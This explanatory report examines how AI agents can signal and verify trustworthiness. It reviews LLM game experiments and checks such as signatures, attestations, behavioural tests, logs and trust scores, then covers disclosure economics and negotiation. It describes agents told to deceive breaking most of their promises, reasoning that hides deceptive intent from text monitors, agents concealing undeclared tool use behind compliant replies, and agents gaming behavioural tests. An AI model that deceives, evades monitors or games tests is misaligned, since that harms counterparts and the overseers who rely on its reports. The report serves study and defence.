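*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, September 2026) reported a broader effect in four small open-weight models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Pairs of agents played four games for ten rounds without knowing when the game would end. In half of the pairs, each agent could send one sentence before choosing. Agents switched actions between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them.

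They also cooperated more. With the payoffs used earlier for each game, cooperation rose from 58.6% to 82.1% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and from 70.6% to 89.1% in the Stag Hunt.

A promise shouldn't matter in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in a repeated game with no known end, the threat of retaliation can make cooperation an equilibrium, and a message can help two agents settle on it. The higher cooperation rate is therefore compatible with theory.

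Results from another game, Harmony, suggest that the messages also helped partly by stopping the models from alternating between actions. In Harmony, cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does, so an agent needs no message to know what to do. Without messages, the models still cooperated only 70.5% of the time, and many were alternating. Across the four games, 91.5% of the silent agents built on Qwen 2.5 7B changed their action in every round. A more capable model might not have this habit.

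Irrelevant text sometimes had a similar effect. Lorè and colleagues took recorded games, replaced the partner's latest message and measured how likely the model was to switch. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered expected switching by 12.9 percentage points, and a few lines beginning "The sky is blue" lowered it by 7.4. For Falcon 3 7B, the irrelevant lines had about as large an effect as the real message. But when the researchers presented the same lines as coming from the partner, expected switching rose in all four models, so the models did respond to the supposed speaker.

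The benefit also varied with the setting of the game. Messages made behaviour steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting. They made it less steady in five, all of which described a social or team setting. The researchers measured steadiness by whether an agent repeated its last action, so the results don't show whether the agent did what it promised in its message.

### One model with three sets of instructions

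So far the agents have mostly been told to maximise their payoff. In their November study, *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) used Gemma 3 12B for every agent but varied the instructions. A neutral agent had no aim beyond its payoff, a benevolent agent was told to avoid deceiving or exploiting others, and a deceptive agent was told to mislead others for its own benefit. No agent could see another's instructions.

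Pairs of agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma for 30 rounds. The software reversed one action in ten at random, so an agent could blame a defection on an accident. After choosing, each agent wrote a sentence that its partner read before the next round.

| Private instructions | Promises to cooperate that the agent broke |
|---|---|
| Benevolent | 0% |
| Neutral | 1.1% |
| Deceptive | 84% |

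The neutral agents kept their word far more often than GPT-5.2 did in the Diner's Dilemma. The models differed, and so did the timing of the messages. The neutral agents' partners read each message only after the round it described, so a false message couldn't change that round's result.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also calculated how much the partner could learn from a message about the sender's next action. The maximum was one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question, because the sender had two actions to choose from. Messages from benevolent and neutral agents carried about half a bit, and those from deceptive agents carried 0.02 bits. But the partner didn't know which kind of agent it faced.

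Honest agents used messages to repair misunderstandings. After both players defected, a neutral agent returned to cooperation 22% of the time with messages and 9% without. Deceptive agents did poorly in the two-player game because their partners could stop cooperating with them. They did better in a four-player game where some agents had to clean a shared resource so that others could harvest it. A deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.76 per round without messages and 7.13 with them, while the others' earnings fell from 2.14 each to 1.38. It claimed to be cleaning while it harvested, and the others couldn't exclude it from the harvest.

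### Reasoning before acting

The experiments give conflicting evidence about how well an agent's written reasoning reveals a false promise. In their July study, Shi and colleagues usually found the deception in the private plan. In the April study, they had GPT-5.1 grade the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. For most models, most of that reasoning showed little or no awareness that the agent was breaking a promise. The April prompts asked only for brief reasoning and assigned the promises in advance, so it is less surprising that the reasoning often didn't mention them.

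The deceptive Gemma agents' written reasoning did not reveal their intentions either. Tirapongprasert and colleagues trained a program to tell from the words in an agent's reasoning whether it meant to keep a promise, and the program did no better than chance. A second program, which read the model's internal activations, separated the two cases perfectly. That result rests on few examples of honest intent, since only 25 of the 1,261 broken promises came from agents that had meant to cooperate before the software reversed their action.

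Time to think doesn't necessarily make an agent more honest. Shi and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Poje and colleagues found that private deliberation increased strategic deception. A buyer can't tell from a polite, careful answer whether the foundry's agent reasoned about the buyer's interests or about what the buyer wanted to hear.

### Stated values and actual choices

An Alignment Card lists promises about particular acts, along with values, such as confidentiality, that should affect many choices. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared the values ten models reported with the values their choices favoured. The models, released in 2024 and 2025, included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.

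The models first completed a standard questionnaire, rating how well 40 short descriptions fitted them. This gave a score for each of ten broad values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. They then answered questions based on 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit. Each question offered four courses of action, each reflecting a different value. The researchers counted how often the models chose each value's action.

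The correlation between the two sets of scores averaged 0.32 for the models, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Forty-seven people who took the same tests averaged 0.41, so people's descriptions of themselves weren't much better. Each correlation compares only ten values, so the difference between 0.32 and 0.41 is too small to support a firm conclusion.

The models' choices, by contrast, were nearly identical, with correlations of 0.99 or higher for every pair. Correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Huang and colleagues conclude that training has given the models much the same values. Another possible explanation is that some of the advice was better. In one question, a parent is upset that an ex-partner plans to introduce their three-year-old to a new girlfriend. The options include proposing a meeting about their earlier agreement and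 insisting on being consulted. Even an adviser who cares a great deal about authority might suggest the meeting. The average choices of the 47 people also correlated with the models' at 0.99, as one would expect if the options differed in quality.

An agent's own conduct may also differ from the advice it gives strangers. A model that would advise a foundry's manager to protect a customer's data may behave differently when it has a sales target of its own.

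### How the question changes the answer

The size of the gap depends partly on how researchers ask about values. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values in pairs, such as truthfulness and privacy. They ranked each model's values from its answers and compared this ranking with one derived from the model's choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas.

When the models had to choose one option every time, the match between the rankings varied widely. The researchers then let the models answer "equal" or "depends" when comparing values in the abstract, and left those answers out of the ranking. The match improved across models, rising from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. The earlier rankings had evidently included many preferences that the models barely held.

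When the models could also abstain in the dilemmas, the match fell to around zero or below for many of them. They abstained so often that too few choices remained to support a ranking. Mahajan and colleagues therefore treat the gap as heavily dependent on how it is measured, and a single figure such as 0.32 shouldn't be taken as a measure of a model's general reliability.

This is a reason for the foundry to keep its declaration short. If it puts confidentiality above speed in nearly every case but has no settled view on speed against cost, it should declare only the first preference, because a complete ranking would look more informative but predict its behavior less well.

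The foundry also can't make its declaration true by pasting it into its agent's instructions. Mahajan and colleagues gave each model its own stated ranking before it faced the dilemmas. A few models then followed the ranking more closely, but many, including the Claude models, followed it less closely. The researchers cite an earlier study in which such instructions improved the match by about 23% with three values but only 4% with six, which is another reason to keep the list short.

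Models are better at following a value when they are given actions to choose from. In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues named a value and asked four models to pick the action that best reflected it. The models were right 88.7% of the time. When the researchers told them to act as someone who held that value, accuracy fell slightly, by at most 6.6 percentage points for any value. But every question included one action written to fit the value. An agent that receives a subcontractor's request for "the usual drawings" has to work out for itself which response would protect confidentiality.

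### What the buyer can infer from a known model

Suppose the foundry truthfully tells the buyer which model its agent uses. If confidential foundries and resellers choose their models in the same way, the buyer's belief stays at 0.7.

The buyer can't use a rate from these experiments as the probability of resale. One model broke 97% of its promises about dinner but only 15% of those about shared effort, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. The comparison between games is a better guide. Agents have often kept promises that they had no reason to break, so if the foundry's agent says that it will send its drawings in a certain file format, the buyer can probably rely on it. A promise not to resell valuable data is more like a promise to order the cheap dish, because the agent could gain by breaking it.

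The foundry's private instructions matter even more. Deceptive Gemma agents promised to cooperate in 89% of the rounds in which they defected. Suppose resellers' agents declare confidentiality at that rate, while agents for confidential foundries always do. After hearing the declaration, the buyer's belief is

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.89) ≈ 0.724.

Sharing the data is then worth about −3.8, so the buyer's agent still declines.

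A model's tendency to be honest could lower the 89%. A reseller's agent with neutral instructions might disclose more than the reseller wanted, since the neutral Gemma agents' messages generally matched their actions. But the agent can disclose the resale only if it knows about it. An honest agent may also pass on a lie from its own principal, as in the scheduling experiment by Chugh and colleagues, so the buyer could learn nothing about the foundry's managers from the model's record of keeping promises, even a perfect one.

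## Checking a declaration before relying on it

A confidential foundry must be more likely than a reseller to produce the evidence the buyer relies on, and the payoffs determine how much more likely. If the buyer believes with probability 0.7 that a foundry is confidential, the odds are 7 to 3, but the buyer shares its data only at odds better than 4 to 1. Evidence multiplies the odds by the chance that a confidential foundry would produce it divided by the chance that a reseller would. This ratio has to exceed 12/7, or about 1.7, to change the buyer's decision. An unverified declaration has a ratio of 1 because a reseller is just as likely to make it.

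| Check | What it establishes | How a reseller could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Who issued the card, and that nobody has altered it | Sign a false card with its own key |
| Delegation chain | Whom the agent acts for, and with what authority | Authorise its own agent in the proper way |
| Attestation | Which software was running at a given time | Run reputable software and sell the file outside it |
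| Behavioural test | How the agent responded to a sample of requests | Behave well during the test |
| Track record | How the agent treated others, as far as they noticed | Sell only what nobody can trace |

None of these checks directly shows what an agent values. They can cover only who the agent is, what it runs on or what it has done so far, but a value such as confidentiality is supposed to guide choices the agent hasn't faced yet.

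### Identity, authority and software

The foundry signs its card with a private key that only it holds. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature fits the card's exact text, but the buyer also has to know that the public key belongs to the foundry. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025), a draft specification for networks of agents, warns about cards that a buyer can check only against the key printed on the card. A valid signature on such a card proves only that whoever made the card signed it, and an impostor can do that with its own key. Microsoft recommends using a registry of known keys instead.

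A delegation chain is a series of signed grants of authority that ends with the agent. *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Singla, 2026) proposes a scheme in which every chain starts with a human or organisation, and no agent can pass on a permission it doesn't hold. A foundry's sales director might authorise a quoting agent, which could then authorise a second agent to read drawings but not to send them anywhere. For each sensitive operation, the receiving side also checks whether anyone has withdrawn the authority. A buyer can learn from the chain whom to hold responsible, but a reseller's chain would be just as valid as a foundry's.

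An attestation can cover how the agent's program was built, which model it uses and what environment it runs in. *Agent Trust Negotiation* (Somoza, 2026) sets out a format that includes a hash of the system prompt. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and any change to the text changes the code. The buyer could use it to confirm that the foundry's prompt is the same as last week's, but could not read the prompt. This is a serious limit, since private instructions separated the honest Gemma agents from the deceptive ones. To address this, an auditor could read the prompt and vouch for its hash, and Somoza allows for outside "witnesses" who check an agent's documents in advance.

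Somoza also notes that an attestation proves what code was deployed when the attestation was made, not that the agent is still running it. For high-stakes work, he recommends running the agent inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can enforce limits on what the program does. The foundry's values would matter much less if the cost sheet never left such an environment in readable form. If it does, an employee can copy the file even when the system is perfectly attested.

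### The Agent Trust Negotiation draft

Somoza's draft combines these checks into one procedure that two agents carry out before they start work. It uses four signed documents, which Somoza calls artifacts:

| Artifact | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Capability Manifest | What will the agent do, on what conditions, and what does it refuse to do? |
| Delegation Chain | Who authorised it? |
| Provenance Attestation | What software is it running? |
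| Session Receipt | What did the two agents agree? |

The first three exist before the agents meet, and the handshake produces the fourth. If the buyer's agent starts the exchange, it goes as follows:

1. The buyer's agent looks up the foundry's agent, fetches its manifest, chain and attestation, and verifies their signatures.
2. It sends a "hello" message with references to its own three artifacts, the capabilities it wants to use, for how long and for what purpose.
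3. The foundry's agent verifies the buyer's artifacts, works out the terms that both sides accept, and returns them as an "offer" with references to its own artifacts.
4. The buyer's agent accepts, or sends a revised request. It can do the latter at most twice.
5. The foundry's agent issues a signed receipt, and the buyer's agent countersigns it.

The handshake must finish within 30 seconds. In step 3, a fixed rule sets each term to the stricter of the two sides' terms. If the foundry's manifest lets the agent keep data after the session and the buyer's allows storage only during the session, the buyer's term applies. If either side refuses a capability outright, the agreement excludes it. The agents can't bargain, so neither can trade a stricter storage limit for a better price.

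To catch terms that two agents define differently, the draft has each capability point to a document that defines it and include that document's hash. If the foundry's definition of a quoting task treats subcontractors as insiders and the buyer's doesn't, the hashes differ. The agents then discover the mismatch before they exchange any data, and must treat the two as different capabilities.

The foundry's promise would naturally go among the manifest's refusals. Somoza makes refusals a standard part of the manifest so that there is signed evidence against an agent that breaks one. But the proposed refusal categories include matters such as moving funds, weapons and medical advice, and not reselling a customer's business data. A rule against outside calls comes closer, though it wouldn't cover an employee who emails the file to a broker a month later.

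The receipt records an identifier for the session, the identities of both agents, the agreed terms, the hashes of all six artifacts they exchanged, and when the agreement starts and expires. It can also point to an entry in a public log that only allows additions, so neither side can quietly change the terms later. It doesn't record what the agents did afterwards. Somoza describes the protocol's role as "evidence, not prevention". In a dispute, the buyer could use the receipt to prove what the foundry had promised, but would need other evidence that the foundry sold the data.

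Somoza's draft is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, but it is not a standard itself. The IETF's page for the draft listed no publication stream, and the draft gave 30 November 2026 as its expiry date. The only implementation it describes is a prototype that nobody has audited for security. Schwartz (2026) reviewed an earlier version and found its use of a separate chain of signatures much more complicated than ordinary web authentication, with no clear benefit. Somoza then simplified how agents find each other but kept the signatures, arguing that auditors need to verify saved copies long after the connection has closed.

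Somoza leaves behavioural evidence and reputation out of the protocol. A reseller with a real identity, proper authority and unmodified software could complete the handshake as easily as a confidential foundry, so checking only those three things barely changes the buyer's odds of avoiding a reseller.

### Testing what the agent does

A test can separate the two kinds of foundry if their agents act differently while the buyer is watching. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes AgentTrust, open-source software that reads an agent's card and generates test requests from it. Some requests fall within the declared skills, some are plainly outside them, and the most informative are near misses. For an agent that declares it can look up current weather, a near miss would be a question about how much snow Boston got last winter.

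A good near miss for the foundry would be "What do other pump makers pay for a housing like this?" The question sounds like part of quoting, but a precise answer would probably reveal another customer's data. Red Hat found that violations cluster around such requests.

AgentTrust scores each test by having a language model rate the agent's reply from 0 to 1 for compliance and by examining a record of the tools the agent used. If the agent used a declared tool on a request it should have refused, its score for that request is halved. A single use of an undeclared tool reduces the agent's entire trust score to zero.

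The second method matters because an agent's reply can conceal what it did. In one pattern that Red Hat describes, the weather agent calls tools that its card doesn't mention, then replies that it can help only with weather. A test based on the reply alone would give it a high score. The buyer would normally see only the reply, so it would need the foundry's permission to use the second method.

Red Hat warns that the model acting as judge may share the tested agent's weaknesses, and that a hostile agent could write replies that appeal to the judge. AgentTrust also covers only single exchanges, while a resale could happen weeks after the quote. To test for resale more directly, the buyer could send a cost sheet with invented figures and see whether they turn up at a competitor. But that takes time and fails if the competitor doesn't reveal them.

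### What a passed test is worth

Suppose the buyer has a test that 95% of confidential suppliers pass and 20% of resellers pass. By Bayes' rule, its belief after a pass is

(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.665 / 0.725 ≈ 0.92.

Sharing is then worth about 5.9 instead of −5, so the buyer's agent shares the data. After a failure, the belief drops to about 0.13 and the agent declines.

The buyer can also work out what the test is worth before it knows the result. Out of 100 suppliers, 66.5 on average are confidential and pass, which earns the buyer 665. Six are resellers that pass, which costs it 240. The net gain is 425, or 4.25 per supplier, so the buyer should pay up to 4.25 for each test. Perfect information would be worth 7 per supplier. Most of the difference comes from the resellers that pass.

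Now suppose resellers learn to recognise the test and 80% of them pass.

| | 20% of resellers pass | 80% of resellers pass |
|---|---|---|
| Belief after a pass | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Value of sharing after a pass | 5.9 | −3.3 |
| Average per supplier tested, if the buyer shares after every pass | 4.25 | −2.95 |

With the second set of numbers, the buyer's agent should decline even after a pass. The greater danger is that it doesn't know the test has stopped working, shares its data with nine suppliers in ten, and loses 2.95 per supplier tested. Without a test, it would have declined every time and lost nothing. Sharing after a pass breaks even when about 55% of resellers pass.

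Repeating the test may not help. Suppose three quarters of resellers recognise the test and always pass, while the rest still pass 20% of the time, which gives the overall 80% pass rate above. A second test removes a few more resellers, but it also fails 5% of the remaining confidential suppliers, so the buyer's belief after two passes is still 0.73. If resellers' results were independent from one test to the next at the original 20% rate, two passes would raise it to 0.98. The buyer would therefore do better to add a different kind of check that resellers can't pass with the same trick.

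### Logs that the agent writes itself

A log can cover an agent's behavior in the weeks after a test ends. Under the Agent Alignment Protocol, an agent records its decisions in a format called AP-Trace, and software compares the entries with the agent's Alignment Card. In Mnemom's sample entry, a shopping assistant considers two products, scores them 0.85 and 0.72, marks the second as sponsored and recommends the first. It also lists the values it applied and notes that it didn't need to consult its principal.

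The software checks whether the agent stayed within its permitted actions, escalated decisions when the card required it, avoided forbidden actions and cited values that appear on the card. A separate function checks for gradual drift over many entries.

These checks can catch an honest foundry's mistakes. If its agent sent a $60,000 quote without the approval that its card requires, the log would show it. The checks are much weaker against a dishonest foundry, because the agent writes its own log. If the agent sells a cost sheet, it can leave the sale out, and if an employee sells it, the agent may have no record of the sale. The values check has the same flaw, since the agent supplies both the values on the card and the values it says it applied.

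The IETF's *VAP Framework* (2026), another Internet-Draft, identifies similar weaknesses in ordinary logs. The operator usually controls them and can alter or delete entries without anyone noticing, and an auditor has no proof that the record is complete. Linking each entry cryptographically to the one before makes later tampering visible, but it doesn't ensure that the agent records every event. A buyer gains more from records that someone else keeps, such as a bank's record of payments to the foundry, though few foundries would hand those over to win an order.

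### Track records and trust scores

Past customers are another source of evidence that the foundry doesn't write itself. Suppose a reseller sells every customer's data and each customer has a one-in-ten chance of tracing the leak and reporting it. The probability that a reseller has a clean record after *n* customers is 0.9ⁿ, so the buyer's belief on seeing a clean record is

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9ⁿ).

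The probability that the foundry is confidential passes 0.8 after six clean deals and reaches 0.95 after twenty. If the chance of tracing a leak is only one in a hundred, the buyer needs 54 clean deals to pass 0.8. If a reseller protects small customers' data until a valuable cost sheet arrives, no number of clean deals is enough, because its record until then is identical to a confidential foundry's.

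AgentMesh turns a track record into a number from 0 to 1,000. According to Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026), the score combines five dimensions. Policy compliance and security count for 25% each, output quality for 20%, and efficient use of resources and collaboration with other agents for 15% each. These are the default rules for how it changes:

| Event | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
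| The agent joins | Starts at 500 |
| A positive signal | Rises by 5 |
| An hour without a positive signal | Falls by 2, but never below 100 |
| A bad event | Falls by 100 times the event's severity |
| A bad event at an agent it has dealt with | Falls by up to 30% as much |

Scores change faster in worked examples elsewhere in the project. The documentation for the *agentmesh-platform* software package shows one compliant data export raising a score from 820 to 838.

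By default, agents deal fully only with other agents that score at least 700, which counts as "trusted". A newcomer at 500 therefore fails the standard handshake and has restricted contact until it gains 200 points, which would take 40 positive signals at 5 points each. The system can automatically revoke an agent's credentials if its score falls below 300. It also quarantines an agent for 15 minutes after 20 failed tool calls in a row.

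Microsoft's rules close some loopholes. Agents can report their own scores, but the handshake ignores them and uses the registry's. An agent can't escape a bad score by creating a sub-agent with a better one, because the parent's ceiling also limits the child. Trust also doesn't pass along a chain. If the buyer trusts a broker and the broker trusts the foundry, the buyer still has to check the foundry. Other agents can endorse the foundry, but endorsements are unsigned for now, so Microsoft advises treating them as information, not proof.

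A high score would still be weak evidence of confidentiality. On the weights alone, an agent with full marks in four dimensions and zero for policy compliance would score 750, enough to count as trusted. The score also falls when an agent is inactive, so an honest foundry that quotes once a week would drop from 500 to 164 between quotes. That rule makes more sense inside one company's network, where a long silence might mean that something has changed, than between companies that trade occasionally. Operators can change the default rates, but that won't make the score reflect a resale that nobody noticed.

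*AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) also describes a trust score that accompanies an agent's identity and reflects its behaviour while running. A buyer faced with several such systems would have to learn what each score measures.

### When silence counts as bad news

A foundry with good evidence has a reason to offer it before the buyer asks, and this can force other foundries to disclose theirs too. Economists trace this argument to a 1981 paper by Sanford Grossman and to Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, published the same year.

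Suppose an auditor gives each foundry a security score of 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100, all equally common. A foundry can show its report or keep quiet, but it can't forge one. Buyers give more business to foundries they expect to have higher scores. If every foundry kept quiet, buyers would expect the average, 60, so foundries with 80 and 100 show their reports. The average among the silent ones then falls to 40, which gives the foundries with 60 a reason to disclose. That leaves an average of 30, and the foundries with 40 disclose too. Only the foundries with 20 remain silent, and buyers treat silence as a score of 20.

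Economists call this unravelling. It suggests that a buyer should read a blank field on an Alignment Card as bad news, the opposite of how Internet Explorer treated missing P3P codes. But it applies only under certain conditions.

The most basic condition for relying on a declaration is that the sender can prove it. A foundry can prove that it passed an audit, but it can't prove that it won't sell a file next month. A buyer learns little from a foundry's silence about resale, because any foundry could make a false promise.

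Disclosure must also be cheap enough. If an audit report costs 15 to provide, a foundry with a score of 40 nets 25 by disclosing. It will disclose if buyers assume a silent foundry scores 20, but not if they assume 30, the average of 20 and 40. Both outcomes are stable. If the report cost 25, the foundry would net only 15, so it would stay silent either way, and full disclosure would be impossible. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) makes the general point that costs prevent unravelling only if they are large enough to outweigh the benefit of disclosing.

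Even a tiny certification cost can keep senders silent when neighbouring types are nearly alike. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models senders whose information differs only in its age. An extra day matters less as information gets older, so at any positive cost of certification, some senders with stale information stay silent. Similarly, a foundry last audited six years ago would gain little by proving that the audit was not seven years old.

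Silence is also ambiguous when a good foundry might have nothing to show. As *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains, unravelling fails when receivers don't know how much evidence a sender has and the sender can't prove that it has none. Suppose half of confidential foundries have had an audit that no reseller could pass. Those foundries show it and get the cost data. Of the silent foundries, 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.3), or about 54%, are confidential. The buyer declines to share with the silent foundries, so it turns away half of all foundries that would have kept its data safe.

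Finally, unravelling depends on the receiver rewarding each small improvement. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies receivers that choose among a limited number of actions, as the buyer does when it either shares its data or declines. In the audit example, suppose a buyer shares with any foundry whose expected score is at least 60. If all the foundries keep quiet, the average is 60 and they all get the data. The best foundry gains nothing by showing its report, so the worst one can hide among the others. In the pump example, the starting belief is too low for this to work, so a confidential foundry has to provide evidence, but only enough to lift the buyer's belief above 0.8.

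### Proving enough without revealing everything

Evidence that is easy to send can still reveal secrets. A full audit report might list the weak points in a foundry's computer systems or name its customers. The buyer can give away secrets too. Somoza points out that handshake messages can reveal the purpose of a session and the principal behind an agent, and that the operators of public logs can see how often agents deal with one another. If a rival noticed the pump manufacturer's agent opening sessions with six foundries in a week, the rival might guess that the manufacturer was planning a new pump.

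Somoza's draft includes a minimum-disclosure mode, in which the agent that starts the handshake presents only the artifacts needed for its request. The other agent can ask for more, and if the first refuses, the handshake fails. An agent in a weak bargaining position may therefore have to reveal more than it wants to.

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. If an auditor has signed a report giving the foundry a score of 80, the foundry could prove that it holds a report from that auditor with a score of at least 60, while keeping the exact score and the rest of the report private. The proof is only as reliable as the auditor, and it covers only what the auditor examined.

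If foundries can choose which statement to prove, they lose some of their privacy. A foundry with a score of 100 would rather prove that it has at least 80 than at least 60, which makes those that prove only 60 look worse, and unravelling begins again. The buyer can avoid this by asking every foundry the same yes-or-no question and ignoring anything more precise. The buyer loses little if the question asks whether the score is high enough for it to share its data.

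## Negotiating terms when values differ

Suppose an audit has raised the buyer's belief in the foundry above 0.8, so the buyer's agent is willing to share the cost data. The two companies still disagree about how long the foundry may keep the data, what a housing should cost and who pays for testing it. Designers of negotiating agents break such a problem into parts.

| Part | What it covers | In the pump example |
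|---|---|---|
| Issues | The points the agents have to settle | Price per housing, days of storage |
| Utilities | How much each possible deal is worth to each agent | A longer storage period worries the buyer and saves the foundry trouble |
| Fallback | What each agent gets if they fail to agree | The buyer goes to another foundry |
| Protocol | Which offers the agents may make, and in what order | They take turns and make at most five offers each |
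| Strategy | How an agent chooses its offers within those rules | Start with a low price and raise it slowly |

Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, compare a negotiation protocol to the rules of chess and an agent's strategy to the way a player picks a move. Companies can agree on a protocol, but each writes its own agent's strategy in private. Zlotkin and Rosenschein therefore looked for protocols under which no company would gain by building a devious agent.

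### Announcing a task and asking for bids

One of the oldest protocols is the Contract Net, which Reid Smith published in 1980. A manager announces a task, potential contractors send bids, and the manager awards one of them the contract. A contractor can split its task and become the manager for a part of it. The pump manufacturer's agent could announce an order for 500 housings, collect bids from six foundries and choose one. That foundry might then announce the machining work to its subcontractors.

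Smith designed the protocol for distributed problem solving, in which one designer builds all the agents to work on a common problem, so a bid can be an honest estimate of how well the bidder would do the job. But a foundry that belongs to someone else will bid whatever it thinks it can get. The basic protocol also has no counter-offers, so if every foundry insists on keeping files for a year, the buyer can only accept that or announce the task again.

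### Conceding step by step

Suppose the manufacturer and the foundry develop the housing together and have to share 100 hours on a test rig and 100 hours in a machine shop. The buyer's agent values each rig hour at 2 and each shop hour at 1, while the foundry's agent values them at 1 and 2. Both get 0 if they don't agree. The numbers come from a benchmark by Albayaydh and Zhao.

An even split gives each agent 50 hours of each resource, worth 150 to each and 300 in total. If the buyer takes all the rig hours and the foundry takes all the shop hours, each gets 200 and the total is 400.

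Zlotkin and Rosenschein's monotonic concession protocol is one way to reach a deal. Both agents make an offer at the same time. In each later round, each agent either repeats its last offer or asks for less. They have a deal when one agent offers the other at least as much as the other is asking for. If both do so at once, a coin toss decides which offer they adopt. If neither concedes in a round, the negotiation ends and each agent gets its fallback.

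The protocol doesn't determine who should concede. The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen had proposed a rule for that in 1930, based on how much each side would lose by giving in. With a fallback of 0, an agent's willingness to risk a breakdown is

(value of its own offer − value of the other's offer) / value of its own offer,

and the agent with the lower figure concedes. Suppose the buyer's agent asks for the whole rig and 80 hours in the shop, while the foundry's agent asks for the whole shop and 60 hours on the rig.

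| | Worth to the buyer | Worth to the foundry | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's offer | 280 | 40 | 11,200 |
| Foundry's offer | 80 | 260 | 20,800 |

The buyer's figure is (280 − 80) / 280, or 0.71, and the foundry's is (260 − 40) / 260, or 0.85. The buyer's agent has more to lose from a breakdown, so it concedes. It has to reduce its claim on the shop from 80 hours to 59 before the foundry's figure becomes lower and the foundry's agent has to concede.

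Rearranging the formula shows that the agent whose offer has the smaller product always concedes. The offers therefore move towards the deal with the largest product, which John Nash had identified in 1950 from assumptions about rationality and symmetry. According to Zlotkin and Rosenschein, John Harsanyi showed that two agents that follow Zeuthen's rule reach Nash's solution.

In this case, maximizing the product gives each agent the resource it prefers. If the buyer also took *y* hours in the shop, the product would be (200 + *y*)(200 − 2*y*), which falls as soon as *y* rises above 0. Giving the foundry some hours on the rig also lowers the product.

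Maximising the product of utilities has a practical advantage over maximising the sum, though *Gains from trade*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the product "makes no intrinsic sense at all". If the buyer's agent declared that an hour on the rig was worth 20 and an hour in the shop 10, maximising the sum would give it everything. Maximising the product would give it the same deal as before, because multiplying all of one agent's utilities by ten doesn't change which deal has the largest product.

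The concession protocol is harder to use with more than two agents. In *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*, Endriss extends the two-agent version to larger groups. With three agents, one agent's new offer can be better for the second and worse for the third, so the designer has to decide whether it counts as a concession.

### How a false declaration pays

Zeuthen's rule and Nash's solution both require both sides' utilities, and each agent knows only what the other has declared. Suppose the foundry's agent declares its true weights, but the buyer's agent declares that an hour of rig time is worth 1 to it and an hour of shop time is worth 1.5.

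The foundry still appears to care more about the shop, relative to the rig, than the buyer does. An efficient deal therefore still gives the buyer the whole rig, but now it may include *y* hours in the shop as well. On the declared weights, the product is

(100 + 1.5*y*)(200 − 2*y*),

which is largest when 100 − 6*y* = 0, so *y* is about 16.7. The buyer's true utility is then 200 + 16.7 = 216.7. The foundry keeps 83.3 hours in the shop, worth 166.7. The lie gains the buyer 16.7 and costs the foundry 33.3, so the total falls from 400 to 383.3.

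The foundry's agent could tell the mirror image of this lie. The table gives the true results, with the buyer's first.

| | Foundry honest | Foundry misdeclares |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer honest | 200, 200 | 166.7, 216.7 |
| Buyer misdeclares | 216.7, 166.7 | 100, 100 |

If both agents lie, the rule gives the shop to the buyer and the rig to the foundry, which is the worst possible division of the hours. Each agent does best when it alone lies, but unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that expects the other to lie does better by telling the truth.

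To lie well, the buyer also needs to know the foundry's true weights. The buyer's gain grows as the ratio of its declared weights approaches the foundry's true ratio of 2, and it can get almost 225. If it overshoots and declares 1 and 3, it gets 75 hours in the shop and none on the rig, which is worth only 75 to it. An honest agent that declares first therefore gives the other side the information it needs to tailor a lie. The agents could reduce this danger by exchanging sealed declarations and opening them together.

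An agent can also gain by lying about its fallback. If the buyer's agent claimed that it could get 150 without a deal, Nash's solution would maximise the product of the gains above the fallback, (50 + *y*)(200 − 2*y*), and give the buyer's agent 25 hours in the shop. The buyer's agent would end up with 225 and the foundry with 150. This lie is easier to challenge, since the foundry can ask to see the rival offer.

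### Hidden, phantom and decoy tasks

Zlotkin and Rosenschein studied similar lies among agents that divide up tasks. In their standard example, two postmen can swap letters before they set out, and each cares only about walking as short a distance as possible.

Suppose two postmen would each have to walk an 8-mile loop alone, and a single trip round it would deliver everyone's letters. If both declare all their letters, they toss a coin to decide who walks the loop, and each expects to walk 4 miles. Now suppose the first postman hides a letter to a nearby address and claims that the other letter needs only a 6-mile trip. The first postman can then refuse to walk the loop, because 8 miles is more than the declared letter would require alone. The second postman, who would have walked 8 miles anyway, takes all the declared letters. The first then walks 2 miles to deliver the hidden letter.

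The advantage disappears if the postmen instead put all the declared letters in one bag and toss a weighted coin to decide who delivers them. With declared trips of 6 and 8 miles, the product rule gives the first postman a 3/8 chance of delivering them. It expects to walk 3/8 × 8 + 5/8 × 2 = 4.25 miles, slightly more than the 4 it would expect if it were honest.

An agent can also invent tasks. A phantom is a task that doesn't exist, such as a letter to a distant address that makes one route look like the agent's natural choice. The weighted coin discourages phantoms because the agent may have to hand over the letter and is penalized if it can't. A decoy is a false task that the agent can produce on demand, for instance by writing a letter on the spot.

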